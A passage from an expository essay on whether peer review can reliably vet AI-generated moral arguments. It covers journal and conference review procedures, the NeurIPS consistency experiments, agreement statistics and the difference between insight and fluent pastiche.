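# Peer review as a model for vetting AI-generated moral arguments: how reliable it is and what would have to change

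## How refereeing works and what vetting AI arguments would ask of it

In peer review, or refereeing, journals and conferences ask experts to read a submission and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. These experts are called referees, or reviewers at conferences. The practice is newer than most academics think. In *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review* (2023), Levy dates its arrival at *Science* to about 1940 and at *The Lancet* to 1976. Before then, editors chose papers on their own judgement. Scholars now usually rely on peer review to decide what to take seriously, which makes it the obvious model for vetting AI-generated moral arguments.

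AI systems can write moral philosophy, and editors already have to deal with such texts. Goldstein recounts in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude, Anthropic's language model. In blinded refereeing, referees are not told who or what wrote a text, and authors are not told who refereed it. Can expert referees working this way tell whether a surprising AI-generated argument is any good, such as an argument that a promise to a dying friend binds less tightly than a promise to a stranger?

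### A manuscript at a philosophy journal

If the essay on promises is submitted to *Ergo*, a general philosophy journal, the journal's *Peer Review Policy* requires the author to remove every sign of identity, including from the file's metadata, and to choose a subject area. The managing editors, who are the only people who know all the names, pass the essay to an area editor. If the area editor reads it and thinks it is more likely to be rejected than accepted, the editor rejects it without consulting anyone, normally within three weeks and with only a brief justification. Academics call this desk rejection, and it happens to roughly two thirds of submissions. The area editor cannot accept a paper at this stage.

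An essay that passes the initial screening goes to outside referees. The editor needs at least two reports to accept it, but may reject it on the basis of one negative report if that arrives first. Each referee recommends acceptance, minor revisions or rejection, and has to give reasons. The editor should ask for minor revisions only when the revised essay would have at least a 90% chance of acceptance. A revised essay then goes back to at least one referee, preferably one who read it before. The area editor decides, and the managing editors approve the decision unless something has gone badly wrong, such as bias or negligence.

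*Ergo* calls this process triple-anonymous, because the area editor does not know the author's name either. The editors of *Ethics*, a leading journal of moral philosophy, describe the same process. Other journals vary the early steps. At the philosophy-of-science journal *BJPS*, the chief editors independently read every paper and discuss it at a fortnightly meeting before an associate editor looks for two or more referees. The *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*'s *Editorial Statement*, an older document, describes a process in which two referees report and the associate editors then discuss the paper as a group, still without knowing who wrote it.

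Levy reports that many philosophy journals reject upward of 90% of what they receive, and Daily Nous' *The First Year of Political Philosophy (the Journal)* reports that one new journal accepted 7% of 374 submissions in 2024. If that journal desk-rejected papers at *Ergo*'s rate, then of every 100 submissions it would reject 93, about 67 of them after a single editor's reading. This is only an illustration, since it combines figures from two journals. Much of what people credit to peer review is one specialist's impression of whether a paper looks publishable, and an AI-written essay would have to satisfy that specialist before any referee saw it.

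### A manuscript at a machine-learning conference

Computer scientists publish their most prestigious work at conferences, where refereeing happens on a much larger scale. ICLR (2026), the International Conference on Learning Representations, reported 19,525 valid submissions in its retrospective on that year's review process. 18,054 referees wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each, and the conference accepted 27.4% of the submissions. All submissions have the same deadline and go through the stages of review together.

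The *Main Track Handbook* (2026) of NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences, describes how the conference reviews a paper on, for example, a new training method. Referees bid for the papers they would like to read, and the organisers use the bids to match papers to referees. Each referee writes a review and scores the paper from one to four on each of quality, clarity, significance and originality, and from one to six overall. Referees also rate their own confidence from one to five. An area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, reads the reviews and writes a summary judgement called a meta-review.

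Until 2026, NeurIPS area chairs wrote their meta-reviews at the end. *Refining the Review Cycle* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes a pilot in which they write a first version before the authors reply, so that authors know which criticisms could lead to rejection and which they can ignore. Under the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines (2026), authors then have from July 22 to July 27 to answer each review in up to 10,000 characters, without changing the paper. Authors, referees and the area chair discuss the paper for a week, and the referees and area chair continue for another week without the authors. The area chair then revises the meta-review and settles the decision with a more senior colleague. An area chair who wants to overrule unanimous referees has to write a justification as thorough as a full review.

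The largest difference from the journal is that a NeurIPS author can reply to referees, and so point out a misread passage, before the decision is made. A referee at *Ergo* who misreads the essay on promises can end its chances there, because the author has no say unless the editor asks for revisions. The chance to reply seems a considerable advantage for an argument whose whole interest is that it is unfamiliar, since a hurried reader will tend to mistake it for a familiar one.

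Conferences also host workshops, which news reports easily confuse with the main conference. A workshop is a one-day meeting on a narrower theme, with its own organisers and call for papers. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops as informal venues for work in progress. It asks organisers to recruit enough referees for three reviews per paper, and allows about a month between the suggested submission date and the last day for decisions. The papers are non-archival, meaning they do not enter the conference's published proceedings.

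ICLR's workshops are similar. In *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, Araujo, Dieng and colleagues (2025) encourage a track for very short papers, such as a modest theoretical result or a re-analysis of someone else's experiment. They exclude AI-generated papers from that track but let organisers propose workshops in which an AI system is the primary author. ICLR's *Call for Workshops* for 2027 still allows such workshops if the proposal states AI's role.

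*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one ICLR 2025 workshop accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. "Accepted at ICLR" can therefore mean that a paper was chosen over about two thirds of the submissions to the main conference, or over less than a third of those to a workshop.

### Filtering, correcting and certifying

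*AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues) lists many purposes for refereeing, among them rigour, originality, the detection of error and misconduct, and public trust in published research. Most of these fall under three jobs: filtering work to direct readers' limited time, correcting errors before publication, and certifying to outsiders that a piece of work meets a standard. Distinguishing these jobs is useful because the same process can do one well and another badly.

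A filter can be useful even when most of what it accepts should have been rejected. Suppose 5% of a set of AI-written essays contain something worth knowing, and 20% of the essays that referees accept do. A philosopher who spends an afternoon reading accepted essays would find four times as many worthwhile ones as in an afternoon with the unfiltered set. But a hospital ethics committee that treated every accepted essay as sound would be misled four times out of five, so the same refereeing would not be good enough for it.

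Editors disagree about whether correction is part of a referee's job. *Ergo*'s policy is that editors and referees are there "to evaluate submissions, not improve them", and that further feedback is welcome but optional unless they ask for revisions. By contrast, under Ethical Theory and Moral Practice's *Review Policy*, referees consider both whether a paper advances the field and how its author might improve it. Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy's *Publication Ethics and Policies* treats preventing scholarly errors as one purpose of review, and provides for corrections and retractions when errors get through.

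The review form for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, suggests how much checking the organisers expect. Referees choose one of five confidence levels, and only those who choose the highest state that they checked the mathematics and other details carefully. Those who choose the middle level, "fairly confident", state that they did not. Some checking no longer involves referees. At ICLR 2026, the organisers used software to find references to nonexistent papers in the submissions. Area chairs and then the programme chairs examined the flagged cases by hand, and the conference rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication.

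Refereeing carries weight outside a discipline because it certifies work. Levy observes that anyone can put an argument on a website and that predatory journals will print anything for a fee, so authors who want a serious hearing need a properly refereed venue. Hiring and tenure committees rely on that certification too. So far, a person has taken responsibility for the certified work. The *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* holds the listed authors fully responsible for their manuscripts, including any part that an AI system helped produce, and its editors regard AI use that undermines the attribution of the contents to them as grounds for rejection. NeurIPS does not let AI systems be authors because it requires somebody to take responsibility for the work. Referees vetting an argument that no human takes responsibility for would have to certify the text alone.

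### Agreement and correctness

The value of a referee's verdict depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is the extent to which independent referees or committees reach the same verdict on the same text, and validity is how well the verdict measures what it is meant to measure, such as soundness or originality.

Referees can be perfectly reliable, in the sense that they always agree, and still be wrong about every manuscript. Suppose three referees read four manuscripts. Two contain sound arguments in clumsy prose, and two contain elegant arguments that depend on a word changing its meaning halfway through. If all three referees like elegance and miss the change of meaning, they will all accept the elegant pair and reject the sound pair.

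Disagreement between referees does, however, set a minimum for their error rate. Suppose two referees each judge whether the arguments in 100 papers are sound, answering yes or no, and they disagree on 30. Exactly one of them is wrong about each of those 30 papers, so their 200 verdicts contain at least 30 errors, or 15%. They may contain many more if the referees make the same mistakes on the other 70. In general, the average error rate is at least half the rate of disagreement. It is therefore worth measuring how often referees agree, as NeurIPS has done with its own reviewers, even though a high rate of agreement would not show that their verdicts were correct.

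The arithmetic holds only if both referees are answering the same question and that question has a right answer. "Should we publish this?" may not have one. If a journal has room for ten papers and receives thirty excellent submissions, two sets of editors could choose a different ten without either misjudging a paper's excellence. In a broadly similar defence of journals, Levy grants that what gets published is somewhat arbitrary but denies that journals therefore fail to select excellent papers. His reason is more radical than a shortage of space. He holds that the quality of a text depends partly on its context, including who wrote it and where it appeared, so a paper has no single fixed quality for referees to detect. This will reassure few of the people who want AI-generated arguments vetted, because they want to know whether a particular argument is good, and a defence of the whole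 selection doesn't settle that.

Measuring the validity of referees' verdicts requires a way to find out later whether they were right. Other researchers can repeat an experiment and fail to get the same result, and a mathematician or a computer program can find an error by checking each step of a proof. Either check can expose a mistaken verdict, whatever the referees thought. Moral philosophy has no outcome or proof check that could overturn a verdict like this. Later critics can use logic to test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but to decide whether the moral premises are true, they have only the same kind of judgement the referees used.

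### Insight and competent pastiche

Insight is the property that matters most in AI-generated moral philosophy. A moral argument is insightful when it gives informed readers a good reason they did not already have. Editors already want something similar, and the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy's *Information for Authors* calls for the highest standards of "clarity and insightfulness of argument". A referee can judge clarity from the text alone, but insightfulness also depends on what readers already knew.

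Competent pastiche is easily the text most often mistaken for insight. It has the form, vocabulary and style of good philosophy but adds no new good reason. The essay on promises would offer an insight if it started from the fact that the dead can no longer release anyone from a promise, and drew from it a consequence that specialists had overlooked and now have reason to accept. It would be pastiche if it only distinguished two senses of "binding", cited the right people, answered a couple of objections and reached a conclusion already in the literature, even if every sentence in it were true. An essay whose central step is new but fails is also pastiche, because it adds no good reason either.

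Pastiche in this sense differs from what philosophers have called bullshit. In the main accounts, which Levy reviews, Harry Frankfurt defines bullshit as assertions made without regard to whether they are true, while Gerry Cohen identifies it as what nobody can clarify. A sincere author can produce competent pastiche, and it can be perfectly clear, so a referee looking for obscurity would miss it.

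Human philosophers write pastiche too, but distinguishing it from insight matters more for a system trained on a large body of human moral writing. A person usually needs years of reading and arguing to write like a good journal article, and tends to learn some things worth saying along the way. The style is therefore weak evidence of substance, and busy readers use it that way. A language model first learns by predicting how existing texts continue, so it can acquire the style directly, which makes the style much less useful as evidence. Novelty is also harder to judge. The system may have trained on far more moral philosophy than any referee has read, so an argument that seems new to two specialists may come from an article they both missed. The same breadth could let it connect two literatures that no single philosopher knows well. The result might be a real insight, but it would be written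 in the same fluent prose as the system's other arguments.

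## How often referees agree about the same paper

Conference organisers can measure reliability by giving the same paper to two separate groups of referees and comparing the verdicts. They rarely do, because it doubles the work. NeurIPS did it in 2014 and 2021, and these two experiments are the best evidence available on how often whole committees agree.

### NeurIPS in 2014

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, picked about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions at random and had two committees review each one. They divided the referees into two groups at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both groups had experts on every topic. Each committee collected reviews of a paper, read a separate reply from its authors and made its own decision. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the results for the 166 papers that went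 through the whole process:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. This was close to the predictions made before the results came out. Cortes had guessed 25%, Lawrence had guessed 20%, and the median answer in a public forecast was around 30%. But the effect on the accepted papers startled researchers. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, and Committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that Committee 2 accepted. Researchers call the share of accepted papers that a second, independent committee would have rejected the "arbitrariness" of the process, and here it was about half.

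Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5% of them and reject three quarters of each other's choices. The real committees did better than that, but not by much. The estimate is rough because so few papers were accepted, and Cortes and Lawrence put the share of accepted papers that would be accepted again in a rerun between 38% and 64%. The design was also flawed because the area chairs, unlike the referees, knew which papers were duplicates and may have treated them slightly more leniently.

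Seven years later Cortes and Lawrence went back to the scores, which ran from 1 to 10, to find out where the disagreement came from. They treated each score as a sum of three parts: the quality of the paper as all its referees saw it, the referee's general harshness or leniency, and the referee's personal opinion of that particular paper. Organisers can correct for harshness by comparing a referee's scores across papers. After that correction, shared quality and personal opinion each made up about half of the remaining variation (their variances were 1.28 and 1.27). "Quality" here means only what the referees had in common, so if they all overrated papers on a fashionable subject, that bias would be counted as quality.

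The estimate that half of the variation in scores reflects a shared view of the paper's quality may be too high. If it were right, the average scores of two groups of three referees should correlate at about 0.75, but Cortes and Lawrence measured 0.55. They also simulated a conference on the same assumption. The simulated committees agreed on a little over 60% of the papers they accepted, while the real ones agreed on half. In such a small sample, that gap could be due to chance. But referees on the same committee also discuss the paper and may move their scores towards each other, and this kind of analysis cannot distinguish that effect from a shared view of the paper's quality.

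Cortes and Lawrence then checked the scores against citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, they found no significant correlation between a paper's average score and its later citations (0.05, with a standard error of about the same size). Among the 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers that they could trace, they found a weak but real correlation of 0.22. They concluded that the referees were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones. One of the rejected papers has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

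This is only limited evidence about validity, because citations measure attention, which a wrong paper can also attract. The accepted papers also all had fairly high scores, which left less variation for a correlation to pick up. The number that best predicted an accepted paper's citations was the referees' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25, and this result is perhaps more relevant to AI-written arguments. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that referees feel confident about papers that are clearly written. If so, fluent AI prose would make referees surer of their verdicts whether or not the argument was any good.

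### NeurIPS in 2021

By 2021 the conference had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers complained that its reviewing had become noisier. That year's chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale and with better concealment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that they duplicated a random 10% of the submissions and gave the two copies of each paper to different referees and area chairs, under different senior area chairs. They did not tell the committees about the experiment, and they gave the copies the old identification numbers of withdrawn submissions so that nobody could spot them. Authors whose papers were duplicated learned of the experiment just before they saw their reviews, and were told to answer the two sets independently.

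At that point 882 duplicated papers were still under review. Both committees accepted 99 of them, and they split on 203, or 23.0%. For the remaining 580, either both committees rejected the paper or the authors withdrew it after seeing the reviews. One set of committees accepted 206 papers and the other 195, for a total of 401 acceptances. In 203 of those cases the other committee rejected the paper, so arbitrariness was 50.6%, almost the same as in 2014. The conference's growth had not visibly made its decisions less consistent.

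How bad is a disagreement rate of 23.0%? It depends on how often the committees would have disagreed by luck. If each accepts 22.7% of papers at random, they disagree whenever one says yes and the other no, which happens 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a measure that compares the two figures:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance) = 1 − 0.230/0.351 ≈ 0.34

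A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The NeurIPS committees' kappa of 0.34 means they eliminated about a third of the disagreement that random decisions would have produced. They agreed on 77% of the papers, but would have agreed on 65% by deciding at random. *Unjournal data update*, from The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions evaluations of research, gives a simpler example of chance agreement, in which two people who each assign a paper to one of six tiers by rolling a die will agree one time in six.

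The same correction applies to rejections. Of the papers that one committee rejected, the other accepted 14.9% and rejected about 85%. A committee deciding at random would have rejected 77% of them, because NeurIPS rejects most papers. The experiment alone therefore gives no reason to think that the committees were better at identifying bad papers than good ones. That claim rests on the citation data from 2014.

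Two features of the experiment could have distorted the result. First, the 118 withdrawn papers count as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%, and kappa drops to about 0.31. Arbitrariness stays the same, because neither committee had accepted those papers. Second, some authors gave up on the copy with the worse reviews and defended only the better one, which would tend to push the verdicts apart. Beygelzimer and colleagues found 50 papers whose authors had commented only on the copy with the higher score. The conference accepted just two of the 50, so this extreme form of the problem can hardly explain the 203 split decisions.

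In the same experiment, discussion barely brought the two committees closer together. Their average scores correlated at 0.575 when the authors first saw them and at 0.586 at the end, after the authors had replied and the referees had read each other's reviews and argued about them. Discussion may still have corrected particular mistakes, but it did little to make the outcome less dependent on which referees reviewed the paper.

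The result closest to moral judgement concerns research ethics. Referees could flag a paper for an extra ethics review, for instance because of worries about privacy or bias. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about which papers to flag. Flagging a privacy problem is a different task from judging a moral argument, but a shared form and shared guidelines do not seem to have been enough to make referees notice the same ethical problems.

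### Why the most selective choices were the least reliable

At NeurIPS, most accepted papers appear as posters, a few get more prominence as "spotlights", and fewer still become full talks, or "orals". The two sets of committees agreed least about which papers deserved this prominence. One set chose 29 of the duplicated papers for orals or spotlights and the other chose 25, with only three papers in common. Of the 48 spotlight recommendations, 26 were for papers that the other committee rejected altogether.

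Beygelzimer and colleagues were able to work out what would have happened at several levels of selectivity because area chairs had marked which posters they would not mind rejecting and which rejected papers they would not mind accepting. The kappas in the last column can be calculated from the other figures.

| What the conference accepts | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | The same, if committees drew lots | Kappa |
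|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% | 0.08 |
| All except expendable posters | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% | 0.25 |
| The actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% | 0.34 |
| Also the near misses | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% | 0.35 |

Some of the rise in arbitrariness would be expected even from random selection, since a committee that accepts 3% of papers at random will reject about 97% of anyone else's choices. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it still falls from 0.34 to 0.08, so the committees really were worse at agreeing on the very best papers. Lawrence gives part of the explanation in a talk, *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*. Paper quality lies along a continuum, and the cut-off often falls where many papers are bunched together. When only a few papers deserve a place, there are also far more opportunities to accept a paper wrongly than to reject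 one wrongly.

Suppose that two committees' scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.586, as they did in 2021. If each accepts its top 22.7%, they will have about 51% of their choices in common, which is very nearly what happened. If each accepts only its top 3.1%, they will share about 26%. To get into the top 3%, a paper usually needs both quality and the luck of having referees who happen to like that kind of work. A second committee will see the same quality, but its referees usually won't like that kind of work as much.

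The actual overlap for orals and spotlights was lower still, at about 11%, though this figure is imprecise because it rests on only three shared papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that the chairs also considered, for example, whether a paper would interest a broad audience, which is probably more subjective than scoring it. They advise future organisers that accepting far fewer papers would make a conference's decisions more arbitrary, while accepting more would not make them much less arbitrary. Picking out the few AI-generated arguments most worth reading would be a similarly selective task, and at that level the committees did little better than chance.

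### Borderline papers and confident disagreements

Many of the 203 papers behind the 2021 result were close calls, and it seems harsh to count it as a failure when one committee narrowly accepts a paper that another narrowly rejects. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore recounted. They treated two verdicts as consistent if an area chair had marked a decision as one that could go the other way and changing it would have made the verdicts match. Disagreement fell from 23.0% to 16.0%.

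The organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had split. In 48% of the responses, the chair said that the paper was borderline and that there had been no real disagreement. In another 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right. The organisers received feedback on only 99 of the 203 papers, and from both sides on 18. The chairs who responded may have been the more diligent ones.

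The recount is fair to the committees, but its 16.0% is not comparable with the 35.1% expected by chance, because committees that decided at random would also look more consistent if near misses didn't count as disagreements. Close calls also matter to anyone who relies on the verdict, since readers can see that a paper was accepted but not how narrowly.

For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two still reached opposite decisions. These were only about one in eight of the splits, and some such cases are bound to occur when each committee has only a few fallible referees. Still, they show that a panel can be unanimous just because of who happened to be on it. This matters in philosophy, where an editor often has only two favourable reports to rely on.

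The chairs' comments suggest that some of the more serious disagreements arose because the committees valued a contribution differently or disagreed about how much its limitations mattered. In others, one committee had found a real problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work. The organisers had promised to accept any duplicated paper that one committee liked unless it had a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. They rejected only four papers on that ground, and in two other cases the committees could not agree on whether the flaw was fatal.

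Perhaps no panel could do much better, because there may be no fact about which of two decent papers is better. The 2021 chairs also surveyed authors, and found that co-authors disagreed about a third of the time when ranking papers they had written together. These co-authors presumably knew the work better than any referee, so their disagreement supports the idea that papers have no single ranking by merit. It doesn't suggest that narrower questions, such as whether a proof is correct or whether a conclusion follows, also lack answers.

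### An estimate for ICLR

Duplicating hundreds of reviews takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate disagreement from ordinary review scores. The most recent attempt, *The Review Lottery* (Huang, October 2026), uses public data from ICLR for 2017 to 2025. Huang first compared how much scores varied between papers with how much they varied between referees of the same paper. He then worked out how ICLR's area chairs had turned average scores into decisions, and simulated two new committees for every paper. With the number of referees ICLR normally used each year, the simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers.

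That looks similar to the NeurIPS result, but the two are hard to compare. ICLR accepted between 31% and 43% of the papers it decided on, and committees choosing papers at random at those rates would disagree on 43–49% of them. Taken at face value, the figures would make ICLR's committees considerably more reliable than those at NeurIPS. But the method probably overstates their agreement. When Huang tested it against the NeurIPS experiment, it gave 21.9% disagreement for committees of four, but the real committees had disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that reached a decision. He suggests that referees' scores converge during discussion, and that his model treats this as agreement about quality.

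Huang is also cautious about whether disagreement is growing. For simulated committees of two, it rose by about 0.6 percentage points a year. But the share of papers withdrawn before a decision also rose, from none in the 2017 data to a quarter in 2025. Most of those papers had low scores, and any two committees would have agreed to reject them. Including the withdrawn papers removes about two thirds of the rise in disagreement, and the remaining trend could easily be chance. ICLR also went from about three referees per paper to about four in 2021, which pushed disagreement down. The result is exploratory, because Huang wrote his analysis plan after he had begun fitting the models and has only nine yearly figures. It is consistent with the 2021 experiment, which also found no clear sign that the growth of machine learning has made its reviewing less reliable.

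### Journals and grant panels

Outside machine learning, most of the evidence concerns pairs of individual referees. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average kappa, among the studies that reported it, was 0.17. If two referees each recommend half of the papers they see, they would agree on 50% of them by chance. A kappa of 0.17 means they agree on about 58%.

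Other studies in their collection used numerical ratings, for which researchers prefer to measure agreement with the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers rather than between referees. If it were 1, all referees would give the same paper the same score, and if it were 0, their scores would not depend on which paper they had read. Bornmann and colleagues found an average of 0.34, so about a third of the variation came from differences between papers.

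Even 0.34 is probably too high. Larger studies found less agreement: reliability fell from about 0.40 in a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 in one of 500. Bornmann and colleagues infer that small studies tend to be published only when their results are encouraging. When they gave large studies more weight, the average was 0.23.

Machine-learning referees appear to agree with each other about as much as journal referees do. A conference committee pools several opinions, so its verdict is more consistent than any one member's and should not be compared directly with a single referee's. Huang calculates from the correlation between the two committees at NeurIPS in 2021 that one referee's scores would have a reliability of about 0.26 if committees had four members, or 0.32 if they had three. Both figures are well within the range for journals.

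Bornmann and colleagues found no significant difference in referee agreement between the natural sciences, medicine, the social sciences, and economics and law. This contradicts an earlier suggestion that referees in the natural sciences should agree more because they share more theory. The comparison did not include the humanities. In economics and finance, Berk, Harvey and Hirshleifer describe a study of eight leading journals in which a referee was only marginally more likely to recommend revision over rejection when another referee had done so. They also mention a finance conference where referees' recommendations correlated at 0.28. Thelwall and Hołyst, in *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality in theoretical papers?*, found only moderate agreement about theoretical physics, which, like philosophy, depends more on argument than on data.

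*Measuring the Agreement of Mathematical Peer Reviewers* argues that kappa cannot be used to tell whether checkable proofs set mathematics apart from other fields. Referees of mathematics papers also judge whether a theorem is interesting, which a proof cannot settle. Low agreement in a field, including moral philosophy, is therefore weak evidence that its questions have no answers.

Studies of grant reviewers report similar figures. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that put the reliability of a single reviewer between 0.17 and 0.37, when researchers usually want at least 0.75. In the paper's own data, 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders, the average intraclass correlations were higher, at 0.50 to 0.65, but still below that standard. Only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable habits of particular reviewers.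 Far more was specific to the application, and over half was unexplained. Training or removing a few eccentric reviewers would therefore reduce disagreement very little.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports an exception. Expert reviewers for a European fellowship programme agreed very well, even in the assessments they wrote before meeting to discuss a proposal. It isn't clear why. The study also cites earlier research in which panel discussions reduced disagreement between members without making the final score more reliable, which is consistent with what happened at NeurIPS in 2021.

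*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research* found that pairs of grant reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether a weaker application deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. Some of this gap is arithmetic, as at NeurIPS, because reviewers who place few applications above the line will automatically agree more often about those below it. The researchers also note that reviewers tend to focus on weaknesses and to agree about them more readily. If that is generally true, referees would be more reliable at rejecting bad AI-generated essays than at finding the ones worth reading.

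### The missing data on philosophy

Very few published figures show how often philosophy referees agree. Research on peer review has largely ignored philosophy, and the data philosophers collect about their own journals tends to cover other things. For example, Daily Nous reports on a survey project by the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association) that gathers review times, acceptance rates and the number of comments authors receive, none of which shows whether two referees reached the same conclusion.

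The closest figures come from grant applications. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a literature review, cites a single-reviewer reliability of 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences combined, against 0.19 for the sciences. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) analysed 23,414 ratings of research proposals in Austria, and Hesselberg and colleagues report that reliability there was higher in the humanities than in the biosciences. So there is no sign that humanists agree less than scientists do. But grant reviewers assess planned work, and they also consider the applicant's record and whether the plan is practical. A referee of the essay on promises would have to decide whether an argument succeeds, and these figures don't measure how often two philosophers would agree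 about that.

Journals already hold much of the evidence needed to measure how often referees agree. According to Daily Nous, Jonathan Weisberg, a managing editor of *Ergo*, has pointed out that a philosophy paper has probably been through several other journals before it appears in print, and that those earlier referees' opinions never become public. If editors pooled their old reports, they could see how often one journal's referees praised a paper that another's dismissed. This would be a rougher test than the one at NeurIPS, because authors revise between submissions and journals have different standards, but it would cost very little.

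There is reason to expect low agreement among philosophy referees. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, worries that referees too often recommend rejection merely because they can think of objections. *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing* (Daily Nous, 2023) lists questions he would like them to consider instead, including whether most other experts would share their verdict. Almost any interesting moral argument is open to objections, so if one objection is enough for rejection, whether a paper is accepted will depend on what occurs to the referees who happen to receive it.

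Rules like *Ergo*'s, which let an editor reject a paper on one negative report, can magnify this. Suppose that 70% of suitable referees would recommend the essay on promises. Two referees chosen independently would both recommend it only 49% of the time, so 51% of the time at least one would want to reject it.

The more selective a journal is, the smaller the share of accepted papers that two editorial teams would both choose. Suppose two teams agreed as well as the NeurIPS committees did in 2021, and each accepted 7% of submissions, as one new philosophy journal did in 2024. On the bell-curve assumption used above, only about a third of the papers each team accepted would also be accepted by the other. The true figure for philosophy could be higher or lower, because its editors reject most papers without consulting referees, and nobody seems to have measured how consistently they do that.

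### Should referees agree?

Some scholars deny that disagreement between referees is a fault. An editor with an essay about promises to the dying may well send it to a specialist on promising and a specialist on the ethics of death. They know different literatures and will notice different things, so there would be little point in asking both if they always agreed. Bornmann and colleagues quote John Bailar, who saw too much agreement as a sign that an editor had chosen referees who were too similar, and Liv Langfeldt, who argued that a panel with low agreement may be highly competent because it represents many views of what good research is. More recently, the philosopher of science Brad Wray argued in *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat* (2025) that critics overemphasize agreement between referees and that the lack of it does not discredit peer review.

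The Norwegian data give this view a little support. Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of a subject would agree more than general panel members. These reviewers agreed slightly less, as one would expect if experts have more developed opinions. But the effect was small, so differences in expertise of this sort can't account for most of the disagreement.

The argument that referees disagree because they have different expertise works best as a defence of individual referees, whose reports an editor can combine. If only one referee knows that an essay's main claim is already in print, the editor can settle the disagreement by looking up the earlier article. The argument is much less convincing for the NeurIPS results, because each committee had already discussed several people's views before deciding, and the organisers had drawn both committees from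 the same pool. If combining different kinds of expertise led to sound judgements, two such committees should usually have agreed. Three or four people may be too few to cover the relevant expertise, but then the decision still depends on which kinds of expertise an author's committee happens to have. Different expertise also doesn't justify a disagreement that arises because one committee overlooked an incorrect proof.

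Hesselberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement between referees is healthy, but add that too much makes a review process unreliable, even if all of it is healthy. They compare it to a thermometer. If two readings taken moments apart differ by 3 °C, nobody can rely on the thermometer, even if there is a good explanation for the difference.

Cortes and Lawrence offer a different reason not to pursue agreement above all else. Since referees will make mistakes whatever organisers do, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that no type of paper is rejected everywhere. An unfamiliar moral argument might then eventually reach a referee who saw its point. But this helps only if the author can submit the paper again elsewhere. It doesn't help a reader who has one verdict on one essay and wants to know whether to believe the argument.

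## What referees notice and what they miss

Two committees that disagree about a paper may have seen the same problems and weighed them differently, or they may have seen different problems. If referees mostly see the same problems, a reader can assume that an accepted paper has no serious flaw that a specialist would notice. If they see different ones, even a unanimous panel may have missed a flaw that one more referee would have caught.

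### What the NeurIPS referees wrote

In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) reexamined the machine-learning reviews from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. They had a language model, Grok 4.5, split 2,319 reviews of 298 papers into separate points, such as a complaint that a method was tested on only one dataset. The model then decided which points raised the same issue, counting a general complaint and a more detailed version of it as a match.

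A typical paper had seven or eight referees across the two committees, and together they raised 27 distinct issues. For 81% of the issues, only one referee brought them up. Each extra referee kept adding new ones, so Liu and colleagues estimated how many issues would eventually appear if the organisers kept recruiting referees of the same kind. They borrowed a method from ecology called Chao2, which estimates how many species live in a forest from how many turned up in only one or two surveys. If many species turned up in just one, there are probably many more that nobody has seen. With m referees, f₁ issues that exactly one referee raised and f₂ issues that exactly two raised, the formula is:

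estimated total = issues seen + ((m − 1) ÷ m) × f₁(f₁ − 1) ÷ (2(f₂ + 1))

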